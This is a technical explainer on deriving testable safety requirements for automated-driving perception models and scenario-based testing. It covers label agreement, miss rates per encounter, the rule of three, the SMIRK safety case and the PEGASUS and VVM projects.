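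No instruction can prevent every disagreement between labelers. At night, a dark shape 60 m away may be a person or a trash can, and the image may not contain enough information to tell. One participant in the November 2025 study thought it impossible to write unambiguous labeling requirements, because images themselves are ambiguous. Labelers can sometimes check later video frames or laser scanner data. Otherwise the accurate label is "unclear", since a majority vote would produce a definite answer that the image doesn't support. The engineers must then decide how to treat such cases in training.

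Engineers can distinguish these causes by having the same labelers label the same images again after a few weeks. Careless mistakes will mostly turn up in different places, while differences caused by labelers' private rules will recur. If a clearer guideline removes a difference, the old wording caused it. Any difference that remains is probably genuine disagreement.

Companies often measure agreement between labelers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

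κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two labelers agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Suppose they examine 1,000 figures, each marks 700 as pedestrians, and they disagree on ten. Then pₒ is 0.99, pₑ is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and κ is about 0.98, which is close to perfect. But if the figures include 30 wheelchair users and the guideline defines pedestrians as people on foot, both labelers may have marked all 30 as non-pedestrians, and each of these omissions counts as an agreement.

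High agreement shows that labelers understood the instruction in the same way, or at least shared the same assumptions, but not that the instruction was right. Choosing the guideline with the highest agreement can favor the wrong rule. Two labelers can both see where a child disappears behind a suitcase, so they will probably agree more closely on visible-part boxes than on whole-body boxes, which require guessing where the feet are. Yet the visible-part boxes might match to the pixel and still put the child 12 m too far away. To compare the two rules, the braking engineers could measure the child's true distance with a laser scanner and check it against the distance calculated from each kind of box.

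## How testable requirements for a perception model are derived

Checking bounding boxes against a laser scanner shows which labeling rule gives the more accurate distance, but not how good the detector has to be. To determine that, engineers have to start from the safety goal and derive the model's requirements from it. In the braking example, the goal is that the car does not hit a pedestrian if it could have stopped in time.

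### From stopping distance to detection range

The stopping distances given earlier, 16 m on a dry road and 23 m on a wet one, assume good tires and a delay of only 0.3 seconds. A requirement also has to hold for a car with worn tires and a busy computer. Suppose the engineers therefore allow 0.5 seconds and a deceleration a of 6 m/s² on a dry road or 4 m/s² on a wet one. The stopping distance is

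d = 0.5v + v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h, the car needs about 23 m to stop on a dry road and 31 m on a wet one. The ODD allows 50 km/h in light rain, so the detector has to find pedestrians at least 31 m away. If the engineers changed the ODD to limit the car to 30 km/h on wet roads, it could stop there within 13 m, and the required detection range would fall to the dry-road figure of 23 m.

A range of exactly 31 m would give the detector only one chance to detect a pedestrian. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 m per second, so if the camera takes ten images per second and the detector works from 45 m, it gets ten images before the car reaches the 31 m mark. However, pedestrians appear smaller at the longer range. With the camera described earlier, a child 1.1 m tall is about 59 pixels tall at 31 m but only 41 at 45 m.

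A longer detection range does not help when a child runs out from between parked cars 12 m ahead. On a dry road, the car travels 7 m before the brakes take effect and hits the child at about 41 km/h. For such cases the engineers need to limit reaction time, for example by requiring the detector to report pedestrians within 0.2 seconds after they become visible. They also have to define success as a lower impact speed, because the car cannot avoid the collision.

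### Misses per image and misses per encounter

An encounter here means one approach to one pedestrian in the car's path. The engineers might write this requirement:

*In at least 9,999 of 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian who is visible from 45 m, the detector reports the pedestrian before the car is 31 m away.*

Developers usually measure something else, which is the share of single images in which the detector misses a pedestrian. Suppose that share is 7%. If misses in different images were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be

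0.07¹⁰ ≈ 0.000000000003

or about 3 in a trillion. The detector would seem to beat the requirement by a factor of more than 30 million.

The images are not independent, though. If a child's coat matches the wall behind her in one image, it will still match a tenth of a second later. In the worst case, the detector misses the same 7% of pedestrians in every image and finds everyone else. The score per image can't distinguish this detector from one whose misses are independent, because both miss 7%, but this one fails in 7% of encounters, 700 times the limit.

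A detector can score very well and still fail in this way. If it never recognizes one pedestrian in 1,000, perhaps because of an unusual costume, the miss rate per image rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the miss rate per encounter is already ten times too high.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima write requirements for sequences of errors. They start from a dangerous behavior of the vehicle, such as an interruption in braking, and work backward through the planner and then the tracker, which follows an object from one image to the next. At each step they ask which inputs could have caused the bad output. They stop at the learned detector because nobody can calculate which images will make it fail. Their requirements limit how often the detector may produce a dangerous sequence of errors.

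In one example, a car at 54 km/h brakes gently for a stopped vehicle. Interruptions in braking that total less than 1.97 seconds can't cause a crash, because the car can make up for them by braking harder. One long interruption is worse than several short ones with the same total, so engineers can concentrate on single, unbroken interruptions.

An actual automated driving system was then tested in a simulator by deleting detections at the most dangerous moment, with 100 runs for each length of gap. No runs ended in a collision after 23 consecutive missed frames, but 17% did after 24 and all did after 27. The calculation had guaranteed safety only up to 16 frames, mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could during the gap. The resulting requirement limits the probability of 24 or more misses among 56 consecutive frames. This limit has to be worked out again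 for each kind of situation, because a car that brakes gently for a vehicle it can see from far away has more time to recover than one that brakes for a pedestrian at the last moment.

### How many encounters a test needs

If the true miss rate per encounter is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

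n ≥ ln 20/p ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the engineers need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. If there is one miss, they need about 47,000 in total.

A detector slightly better than required will probably fail this test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

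If a test car comes across ten suitable pedestrians an hour, collecting 30,000 encounters takes 3,000 hours, or 75 weeks of full-time driving. The engineers can use ordinary drives, since the detector's task is the same whether or not the driver brakes. But 30,000 images of the same few people would not be enough. If the engineers want the same assurance for each of the nine combinations of lighting and rain in the ODD, they need 270,000 encounters.

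Developers can try to split the target between several components. One engineer told Habibullah and colleagues that his team runs different sensors and algorithms in parallel, so that they are very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. If two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 100 and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. Showing a rate of 1 in 100 takes only about 300 encounters per detector. However, the misses may not be independent, because a child behind a parked van is hidden from the camera and may be hidden from the second sensor too. The engineers would have to show that the two detectors rarely fail together, which again takes many encounters.

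### From a safety objective to an error rate per image

The limit of 1 in 10,000 is only illustrative. In aviation, engineers can derive such a limit from a safety objective, which is the highest acceptable probability of a harmful event. They normally assign these probabilities to hardware, not software. In July 2025, Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, published a method for extending these probabilities to learned components. A trained model always gives the same output for the same image, but the images it receives vary, so engineers can treat the frequency of its errors like a failure rate.

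The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. An earlier safety analysis had allowed 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights. With an average of two signs per flight, the limit for each taxi operation is 2 in 10,000, or 0.0002.

The system looks at 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least six of them. It therefore fails if the model misses the sign in seven or more. If q is the chance of a miss in one image, and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

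P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches 0.0002 when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the probability of failure down to about 0.00005. A model that misses one image in ten is thus good enough, on paper, for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

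The method also yields a number of test images. If the measured miss rate may differ from the true one by at most ε, except with probability δ, the number needed is

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²)

Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001, which gives 26,393 independent images. The figure is pessimistic because the formula assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed.

Pai acknowledges that successive images of a sign are not independent, but argues that this does not invalidate the requirements, because engineers use the formula only to set them and must then verify them on real, correlated images. This approach works if they verify the limit for the whole taxi operation as well as the limit per image. A model that misses every image of the dirtiest 10% of signs, and no others, would meet the limit per image but fail in 10% of operations, 500 times the allowed rate.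 Verifying the limit for the operation directly requires about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a failure, by the rule of three.

The method does not yet cover false alarms. It assumes that the scene contains nothing that looks like a "No Entry" sign. Pai warns that the requirements are too optimistic until the method includes false alarms. These matter a great deal in the braking example, since a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind.

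### AMLAS and the SMIRK safety case

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a process from the University of York for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. Turn them into measurable requirements for the model.
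3. Write requirements for the data, then collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Install it in the full system and test that system.

Each stage ends with its own argument, and the process produces 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. AMLAS prescribes the steps, but developers choose the numerical values.

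*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The ODD is deliberately tiny: a rural road on a clear day, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly check compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects the detection if the two differ too much. This is meant to keep the car from braking for objects such as traffic cones.

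The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The hazard analysis split this requirement into two parts, one covering missed pedestrians and the other unnecessary braking. A missed pedestrian is likely to be killed, but the driver can still brake. Unnecessary braking can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing to counteract it. The limits therefore allow misses in 7% of images but false detections in only 0.1%.

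These are the main numerical requirements, with the results on the verification data:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

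SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm and process at least ten images per second. It met both requirements easily, with a largest position error of 13 cm and a longest processing time of 52 milliseconds.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but it is doubtful that it met the one for sequences. The requirement as written is that 99% of sequences contain no more than one miss. The test report instead allows 3% of sequences to contain more than one. In the complete system 2.3% did, which meets only the looser limit. Borg and colleagues took the 93% threshold from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it worked for SMIRK, rather than calculating it from an acceptable number of collisions, as Pai's method would.

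The results for sequences also show that real misses are far from independent. Within 80 m, the detector alone missed a pedestrian in 210 of about 152,000 images. If those misses had been scattered at random, about three five-image sequences would have contained two or more, but 201 did. Many of the misses seem to have involved people only partly in view at the edge of the image, and a person cut off in one image is usually still cut off in the next.

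The anomaly check reduced false detections but made the other three results worse. Most of the additional misses involved the only man in the verification data, a construction worker. The check raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed him from 54 to 2,600. For the only woman, who wore business clothes, the number rose from 74 to 87. None of the three human figures in the training data wore work clothes, so the check probably rejected the worker because he looked different from them. SMIRK also keeps treating a rejected object as an anomaly, so one wrong rejection can cancel every later detection of the same person.

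The wording of the requirements did cover this case. One requires SMIRK to identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance", but it has no miss-rate limit of its own, and the overall miss rate stayed well below 7%.

For the system tests, Borg and colleagues chose 25 pedestrian scenarios that cover every pair of values for conditions such as distance, speed and walking direction. SMIRK started to brake at the first possible moment in all 25, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a woman ran toward the car from 20 m away while it approached at 16 m/s, and it had hardly slowed when it hit her. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 m away and the car slowed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s. Both count as passes because the requirement is only to start braking. SMIRK did not brake in any of 13 further scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids.

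Twenty-five encounters without a missed pedestrian would show only that the miss rate is below about 12%, even if the researchers had drawn them at random. The verification data contain 208,884 images, but nearly all come from 1,848 simulated scenarios with the same three people. SMIRK is useful mainly because everything about it is public, which lets others find problems like these. The researchers say that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

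### Human vision as a yardstick

To make a phrase like "irrespective of appearance" testable, engineers have to specify how much an image may change before they accept a missed detection. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases this limit on human vision. If a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the model's either.

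They measure the change with an existing score for image quality called visual information fidelity, or F, which is 1 when an altered image is as good as the original and falls toward 0 as it gets worse. The visual change is

Δ = 1 − F

and counts as 0 if people can't see the alteration or if it improves the image. This puts different kinds of damage on a single scale. It also allows for the fact that brightening helps a dark photo and ruins a bright one.

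About 2,000 people took part in the experiments. They saw each photo for 0.2 seconds and then said whether it showed a car. The researchers altered the photos in eight ways, including blur, frost, noise and changes in brightness. They then sorted the answers by Δ and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. This point was 0.84 for frost, 0.77 for contrast and 0.98 for blur. The requirement for frost is therefore that a model must be at least as accurate on frosted images with Δ up to 0.84 as on the originals.

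A second version of the requirement is that the model's answers stay consistent before and after the change, whether or not they are right. Engineers can therefore test it on unlabeled images. The limit for frost under this version is 0.91.

The image classifier ResNet50 failed both versions for noise. Its accuracy on noisy images was only 0.45 percentage points lower than on the originals, with a standard error of 0.61 points, so the drop may have been chance. It failed because the test requires 95% confidence that accuracy does not drop. With that much uncertainty, a model would have to score about one point better on noisy images than on clean ones to pass. Engineers who adopt the method would do well to allow a small drop.

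The requirement is also relative to how the model performs on clear images. A pedestrian detector that misses 30% of people in clear images meets it if it also misses 30% in frosted ones, so the engineers still need a separate limit on misses per encounter. The image-quality score works for changes such as blur and noise, but not for a suitcase that hides half a child. The limits also depend on the images used, and the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on a collection of much smaller photos. The braking engineers would have to repeat the experiment with pedestrians and their own camera, though this takes fairly little effort, since Hu and colleagues needed less than 20 minutes of total viewing time for the altered images of each type.

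It is less clear that human vision is the right standard for emergency braking. The system is meant for moments when the driver has failed to react, and in some of them a person could not have seen the pedestrian. Engineers may therefore want the detector to do better than people at night or in fog. The 0.2-second limit also makes the standard lenient, because a driver usually has longer to look.

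### From the model to its data

All these methods produce a number for the model, but there is no comparable formula for turning that number into requirements for data and labels. For example, the stopping distance determines that the braking detector must work from 45 m, but it doesn't determine whether that takes 1,000 children in the training data or 50,000.

Engineers in the car industry describe the same difficulty. Breaking requirements down into smaller ones came up in all seven of the group interviews mentioned earlier, and 90% of the 19 participants discussed it. Habibullah and colleagues found that the traditional approach works up to a point. One participant starts with a top-level requirement, such as no more than one collision in a billion hours, divides the system into functions and gives each function a share of that limit. Another can estimate how accurate perception must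 be from what a function has to do.

That second participant can't tell how precise the labels must be, because this depends on how the software works. The developers have to translate the accuracy requirement into a data requirement, and the participant warns that something can be lost in each such translation. A participant who works on image quality can measure sharpness objectively but says that its effect on a model's performance is "not at all linear". A third says that a small error somewhere in the chain can make the whole system fail, not just perform slightly worse. Engineers therefore can't assume that doubling the precision of labels will halve the errors, or that slightly worse labels will do little harm.

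Some participants had trouble even with the numerical performance target for the model. One wondered whether finding every pedestrian would be good enough if half of all detections were false. Others had received precise requirements from customers, but these were impossible to meet with the data those customers supplied.

Several teams therefore start with rough requirements instead, test the system in scenarios and refine the requirements based on how it behaves. One participant thought it impossible to capture the behavior of an autonomous vehicle by starting with requirements and breaking them down. Habibullah and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that data scientists without a software background often build the learned components. That may contribute, but software engineers would also have no formula for the number of children. Teams probably can't avoid testing and refining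 at this step, but with a fixed limit on misses per encounter they at least know when to stop.

### Driving models without a perception output

A requirement for detection range applies only to a system that contains a detector, and an end-to-end driving model may not have one. Such a model is a neural network, or several trained together, that takes in camera images and outputs a planned path or commands for steering and braking. It must represent a child in the road internally, but only as part of a long list of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning, so a tester has no statement such as "pedestrian, 31 m ahead" to mark right or wrong.

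Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept this as a limit of their method. They can work out which interruptions in braking are dangerous, since that depends only on the vehicle and the road. But they can't trace a dangerous interruption back to a sequence of missed detections if the parts of the system exchange numbers that people can't interpret. The perception contracts proposed in 2026 have the same limitation, because they compare the perception software's output with the true state of the world.

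Developers can train a separate network, called a decoder, to read the positions of pedestrians from the model's internal activations. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that a decoder recovers only part of the information. It may locate a child correctly while the part of the model that plans the path uses other information, so the decoder's low miss rate does not show that the car will brake.

The engineers can instead set the requirement on the car's behavior and require it to start braking by the 31 m mark in at least 9,999 of 10,000 encounters. By the rule of three, they still need 30,000 encounters, but these are harder to collect. In most recordings of ordinary driving, the human driver has already slowed down for the pedestrian, so the engineers need a simulator to find out what the model would have done. They also have to repeat the test after every retraining, because a change meant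 to improve lane keeping may affect how the car brakes for children.

Hu and colleagues' consistency requirement may carry over more easily, because testing it takes only a model's inputs and outputs. For example, engineers could require that frost people can see through does not shift the planned path by more than 20 cm or delay braking by more than a tenth of a second. The experiments by Hu and colleagues covered only the classification of single images, so someone would first have to measure how much frost it takes to change the way people drive.

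## How the PEGASUS project derived tests from an operating domain

Thirty thousand encounters is a lot of testing for one function, braking for pedestrians. A car that drives itself on a motorway also has to follow, overtake and react to whatever other drivers do. The most direct test, letting the car drive and comparing its fatal accidents with those of human drivers, takes far too long. The German research project PEGASUS therefore set out to replace most of this driving with scenarios derived from the conditions in which the car is supposed to operate.

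### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out the distance for the United States. Their best-known figure follows from the rule of three. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade article about the study, explains, they took the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked how far self-driving cars must go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse:

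ln 20/(1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to complete the test driving. The test roads must resemble the ones people normally drive on, and the software must stay the same throughout. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers can require much more driving, in some cases hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

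Fatal accidents are rarer on motorways, so demonstrating safety there requires a longer test distance. *How Safe Is Safe Enough* (Steininger, 2019), a presentation about PEGASUS by the certifier TÜV SÜD, gives the average distance between fatal motorway accidents as 614 million km. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated car halves the risk would take ten times that distance, 6.14 billion km.

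A rough check supports the factor of ten. Over 6.14 billion km, human drivers would have ten fatal accidents on average, and a car twice as safe would have five. If testers count five, the car is probably safer than a human driver, but human drivers would also have five or fewer about 7% of the time. If they count four, that chance falls to 3%. With a much shorter test, testers could hardly distinguish a car twice as safe from a human driver.

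### The motorway chauffeur

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) coordinated PEGASUS, which ran from January 2016 to June 2019. The project's 17 partners included Audi, BMW, Daimler, Opel, Volkswagen, Bosch, Continental and TÜV SÜD. Form's *PEGASUS Method for Assessment of Highly Automated Driving Function* gives the budget as about €34.5 million, including €16.3 million in subsidies. DLR's project web page, *PEGASUS*, describes the existing approval tests as either too slow and expensive or incomplete.

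The partners chose one example, a "highway chauffeur" that drives at up to 130 km/h on motorways, changes lanes, follows other cars through traffic jams and brakes in emergencies. It is a Level 3 system under SAE J3016, so the driver may look away but has to take over when prompted.

The first description of the system had several gaps, even though a motorway seems like an easy domain, with no cyclists or oncoming traffic. *PEGASUS* (Speh, Brade and colleagues), Bosch's final report on its share of the project, lists some that Bosch pointed out. The car was supposed to recognize a breakdown on the shoulder by its warning triangle, but the stranded driver might not have set one up. It was supposed to detect a wet road from its own driver switching on the wipers, but that driver might be reading. It was also supposed to estimate the road's grip in a bend, when it would be too late to slow down.

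Bosch considered a rain sensor too unreliable to replace the driver's manual control of the wipers. In the revised description, the car receives information about wet roads and grip by radio from the roadside, and it must obey traffic lights because some motorway tunnels have them. Engineers found all of these points by reading the description critically, before anyone had run a test.

### Collecting traffic and describing it in layers

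The method starts with a description like this one and ends with a safety argument for the system. Göhner, Löcklin and Weyrich condense it into five main steps in *Vorgehensweisen zum systematischen Testen auf Basis der PEGASUS Methode*, while the project's own chart has about 20 numbered boxes.

Engineers begin with two kinds of sources. Laws, standards and guidelines tell them what the car must do. Recordings from test drives, driving simulators, accident databases and long-term studies of ordinary drivers show them what happens on the road. The source of a scenario matters later, because it determines what a test result means. Speh and colleagues distinguish cases such as these:

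| Source of the scenario | If the automated car passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that human drivers caused | It did better than a human driver | It did no better than a human driver |
| Near misses that human drivers handled | It can do what human drivers can | It lacks an ability that human drivers have |
| Dangers that only automation creates | It earns no credit | The result counts against it |

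If engineers simplify an accident while reconstructing it, the car may pass a test that is easier than the real event and get credit for avoiding a crash it would have had.

To describe each scene in the same way, the project sorted its contents into layers. Form's slides show five, and a later version has six, which the software company Synopsys lists in order:

1. the road, with its geometry and surface
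2. fixed infrastructure such as signs and barriers
3. temporary changes to the first two, such as roadworks
4. vehicles, people and other movable objects
5. the environment, such as weather and light
6. digital information, such as map data and radio messages

The PEGASUS layer model closely resembles the attribute tree in PAS 1883, except that it splits scenery into three layers and describes a single scene rather than everything the system supports. Engineers can also use the layers as a reminder to check how a change in one affects the others. For example, an engineer who adds rain on layer 5 has to lower the road's grip on layer 1, and the other drivers on layer 4 may slow down.

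### From words to single values

PEGASUS then describes each scenario at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is in words, so that experts can discuss it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and a range for each. In a concrete scenario every parameter has a single value, and a simulator can run it. Both Form and Steininger use the example of a car that approaches the end of a traffic jam:

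| | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Three-lane motorway in a curve | Lane width 2–4 m, radius 600–900 m | 3 m, 700 m |
| Sign | Speed limit of 100 km/h | Position 0–200 m | 150 m |
| Traffic jam | Moves slowly | End of the jam at 10–200 m, speed 0–30 km/h | 40 m, 30 km/h |
| Automated car | Approaches in the middle lane | Distance 50–300 m, speed 80–130 km/h | 200 m, 100 km/h |
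| Weather | Summer, rain | 10–40 °C, drops of 20–100 µm, rainfall 0.1–10 mm/h | 20 °C, 30 µm, 2 mm/h |

The logical scenario, derived from a single sentence about a traffic jam, has ten parameters. Trying only five values of each would produce 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, concrete scenarios. Someone who knows the subject also needs to check the numbers. The scenario's range for raindrop size, 20 to 100 µm, is typical of fog, whereas raindrops usually measure at least 500 µm, so a simulator that used this range would simulate fog instead of rain.

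The scenarios go into a database run by fka, an engineering company in Aachen. As Zlocki (2019) describes, the database takes in recordings from different sources, sorts the events into logical scenarios and records how often each parameter value occurs. Testers can then request a logical scenario with these frequencies, or concrete scenarios for a simulator or a test track. Shared standards help different tools use the same material, and ASAM (2021) describes how the project used these standards with the commercial simulator CarMaker.

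### Simulator, track and road

Each logical scenario goes to the simulator first. A program varies the parameters and searches for collisions and other violations. When it finds one, it tests nearby parameter values to locate the border between safe and unsafe cases.

Testers run only selected scenarios on the track, including critical cases from the simulator and tests that regulations or consumer ratings prescribe. Steininger shows the car under test on a three-lane track, surrounded by remotely guided vehicles. In one test, a vehicle moves into the car's lane from the left. In another, a dummy car moves in from the right, and its soft body limits the damage if they collide.

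On public roads, testers choose the route, the weather and the time of day, but they do not script what happens. They add any unexpected situations they encounter to the database. The method therefore still includes road driving, though more to find missing scenarios than to produce an accident rate.

Most of the testing happens in the simulator, so it matters whether the simulator's results are right. On a poster about the project, Groh, Wagner and colleagues write that nobody can validate a simulation as a whole. They propose running the same scenario on a real road and in the simulator. If the results agree, testers can use the simulator for variations of that scenario. This leaves unresolved how far a variation can depart from the original before the agreement no longer supports the simulator's results.

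### One cut-in, many results

Suppose the automated car is driving at 130 km/h when another car moves into its lane 25 m ahead, at a steady 100 km/h. The gap shrinks at 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s. Engineers judge how dangerous this is with criticality measures. A common one is time to collision (TTC), the time until impact if both cars keep their speeds. Here the TTC is 25/8.3 ≈ 3 s.

Another measure is the deceleration that the automated car needs to avoid a collision. If g is the gap, w the closing speed and t the delay before the brakes take effect, this is

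a = w²/(2(g − wt))

With no delay the car needs only 1.4 m/s², which is gentle braking. With a delay of one second it has 16.7 m left and needs 2.1 m/s². Varying the gap and the delay gives these results, in m/s²:

| Gap | TTC | No delay | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 4.8 s | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 25 m | 3.0 s | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 15 m | 1.8 s | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 13.9 |
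| 10 m | 1.2 s | 3.5 | 6.0 | 20.8 | crash before braking |

If the car can slow at 8 m/s² on a dry road, it crashes in three of the 16 cases, all in the lower right corner. The smallest gap it can handle is 8.3t + 4.3 m, so the border between passing and failing is a straight line, and each extra tenth of a second increases that gap by 0.8 m.

Avoiding a crash may not be enough, because hard braking endangers the traffic behind. Speh and colleagues describe a similar case in which a motorcycle cuts in sharply while another vehicle follows the automated car. They want the car to brake early and gently, perhaps moving slightly toward the edge of its lane. If the engineers therefore limit braking to 3 m/s², seven of the 16 cases fail, and the smallest acceptable gap becomes 8.3t + 11.6 m.

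Engineers can work backwards from the gaps found in traffic to set a limit on the car's response delay. If recorded traffic includes cut-ins at 15 m and the car should not brake harder than 3 m/s², its perception, planning and brakes must together respond within 0.4 seconds.

Two cut-ins with the same TTC can require very different braking, depending on the other car's speed. If the other car enters 25 m ahead at 80 km/h instead of 100, and the delay is one second, the automated car would need to brake at 8.7 m/s², which it can't do, so it crashes. If the other car enters 15 m ahead at 100 km/h, the automated car needs only 5.2 m/s² and can stop the gap from closing. The TTC is 1.8 s in both cases, so a tester who ranked cut-ins by TTC would rank these two equally. TTC also gives no warning when a car cuts in 5 m ahead at exactly 130 km/h, because the gap isn't shrinking, even though the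 slightest braking by that car could cause a crash.

Testers can't run every scenario, so they group similar ones and test one from each group. They assume that a car that passes the chosen scenario would pass the others in its group. That assumption would fail for a group called "cut-in at 25 m". Speh and colleagues recommend using the unselected scenarios as variations, which would expose such a group without adding many tests.

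Criticality measures also help to filter recordings. Dangerous events that the filter misses go untested, and when it picks a harmless event, passing that easy test still counts in the car's favor. Speh and colleagues point out a more serious limitation: the filter doesn't work for dangers that come from the automated car itself. An empty road under a bridge is harmless in every recording of human drivers. It becomes critical only when a perception model mistakes the bridge's shadow for an obstacle and the car brakes, and no measure applied to the recording can predict that. Many errors of learned components are like this, so engineers have to find them by analyzing the system.

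### What a pass contributes to the safety argument

PEGASUS rates each test in four stages, and a car need not pass all of them. In one of Steininger's examples, the car fails the first two stages but passes the other two and the test overall. Bosch wanted the rating to include blame as well, as traffic law does. In its example, a car approaches quickly in the left lane while a slower car on the right is about to reach a truck. At first either driver could speed up or slow down, and it is hard to say who should. Once the slower car swings out without signaling, the faster one can only brake, and a tester can easily judge whether it did. The partners liked the idea and discussed it, but decided they could not develop a measure of causation before the project ended.

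They also discussed a single number for the safety of the whole system, and gave up on it. Speh and colleagues explain why by splitting the probability of an accident into three factors:

P(accident) = P(potentially critical situation) × P(it becomes critical) × P(accident once critical)

Tests such as the cut-in mostly estimate the last factor. The other two depend on how the automated car drives the rest of the time, and recordings of human drivers can misrepresent them. A car that always keeps the proper distance leaves a larger gap in front, so other drivers will probably cut in more often. If it crashes half as often per critical cut-in as a human driver but meets three times as many, it has 50% more cut-in crashes. People are also good at defusing situations early, for example by letting someone in, and nobody knows how many accidents they prevent that way.

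This makes it hard to show that a car meets the 2017 standard of a German ethics commission, cited by Steininger, that automated driving is acceptable if it promises less harm than human drivers cause. The method can show that a car handles certain cut-ins better than a person would, but it can't combine such results into an accident rate.

The final step is the safety argument, which links the top-level goals to the tests and their results. Its purpose was to justify the method, so a manufacturer would still have to argue that its own car is safe. According to Speh and colleagues, even some of the partners mistook the safety argument for an argument that a particular car is safe.

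### What the project left open

The partners presented their results at a test site in Ehra-Lessien in May 2019. Elektroniknet's *Project Pegasus* describes a continuous process that runs from shared data through simulation, track and road tests to a recommendation on whether to release the system. This was an advance, because every manufacturer had previously used its own procedure. Steininger's summary describes a more modest result, consisting of a method for Level 3 systems and an example set of tools.

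PEGASUS did not cover city driving. Steininger names it as a future extension, along with country roads, higher levels of automation and safety evidence for AI. Successor projects, such as those in Galbas (2020), *V&V Methods*, took up urban driving. Bosch's work on test scenarios excluded misuse and handovers to the driver. Leaving out handovers is more surprising than leaving out cities, because a Level 3 car depends on the driver when it reaches the edge of its ODD.

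Simulating perception errors was another open problem. Bosch built radar and camera models that reproduce effects such as a limited field of view and objects hiding one another. However, there was no accepted measure of how closely a sensor model has to match the real sensor, and Speh and colleagues left this to later research. In the cut-in, if the simulated camera detects the other car after 0.2 seconds, the automated car can handle any gap over 6 m on a dry road. If the real camera takes a full second, perhaps because half of the other car is still in the next lane, the limit is nearly 13 m. At gaps between these two limits, the automated car would pass the simulated test but crash on the road.

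Speh and colleagues write that the partners also could not guarantee that their list of scenarios was complete or determine how likely a concrete scenario is, and they describe their own use cases as examples. They warn that if gaps like these remain, the method could systematically approve cars whose risk is unacceptable. Steininger concludes from the statistics that nobody can prove before the launch that the cars are as safe as expected, and that manufacturers therefore have to keep monitoring and improving them afterwards. Customers would then drive many of the billions of kilometres that the partners had hoped to avoid.

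## How later projects and rules extended scenario-based testing

PEGASUS left the testing of automated cars in cities to its successor projects. The largest, Verification and Validation Methods (VVM), began in July 2019 and used the urban intersection as its example. It dealt with vehicles that don't need a driver to take over. In *VVMethoden*, the final report of the toolmaker dSPACE, Spot (2024) explains that VVM supplemented recorded data with analytical methods for finding scenarios. The project also made developers consider from the start how they would test the system.

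### VVM and the urban intersection

PEGASUS mostly used scenarios to test existing systems, whereas VVM also used them to decide what a system should do. *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (Galbas, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of "core scenarios" for a given ODD, which are logical scenarios, as in PEGASUS. The set should be as small as possible, contain no overlaps and represent the ODD "sufficiently" completely. Engineers use the same set to look for hazards, define the car's behavior and plan the tests.

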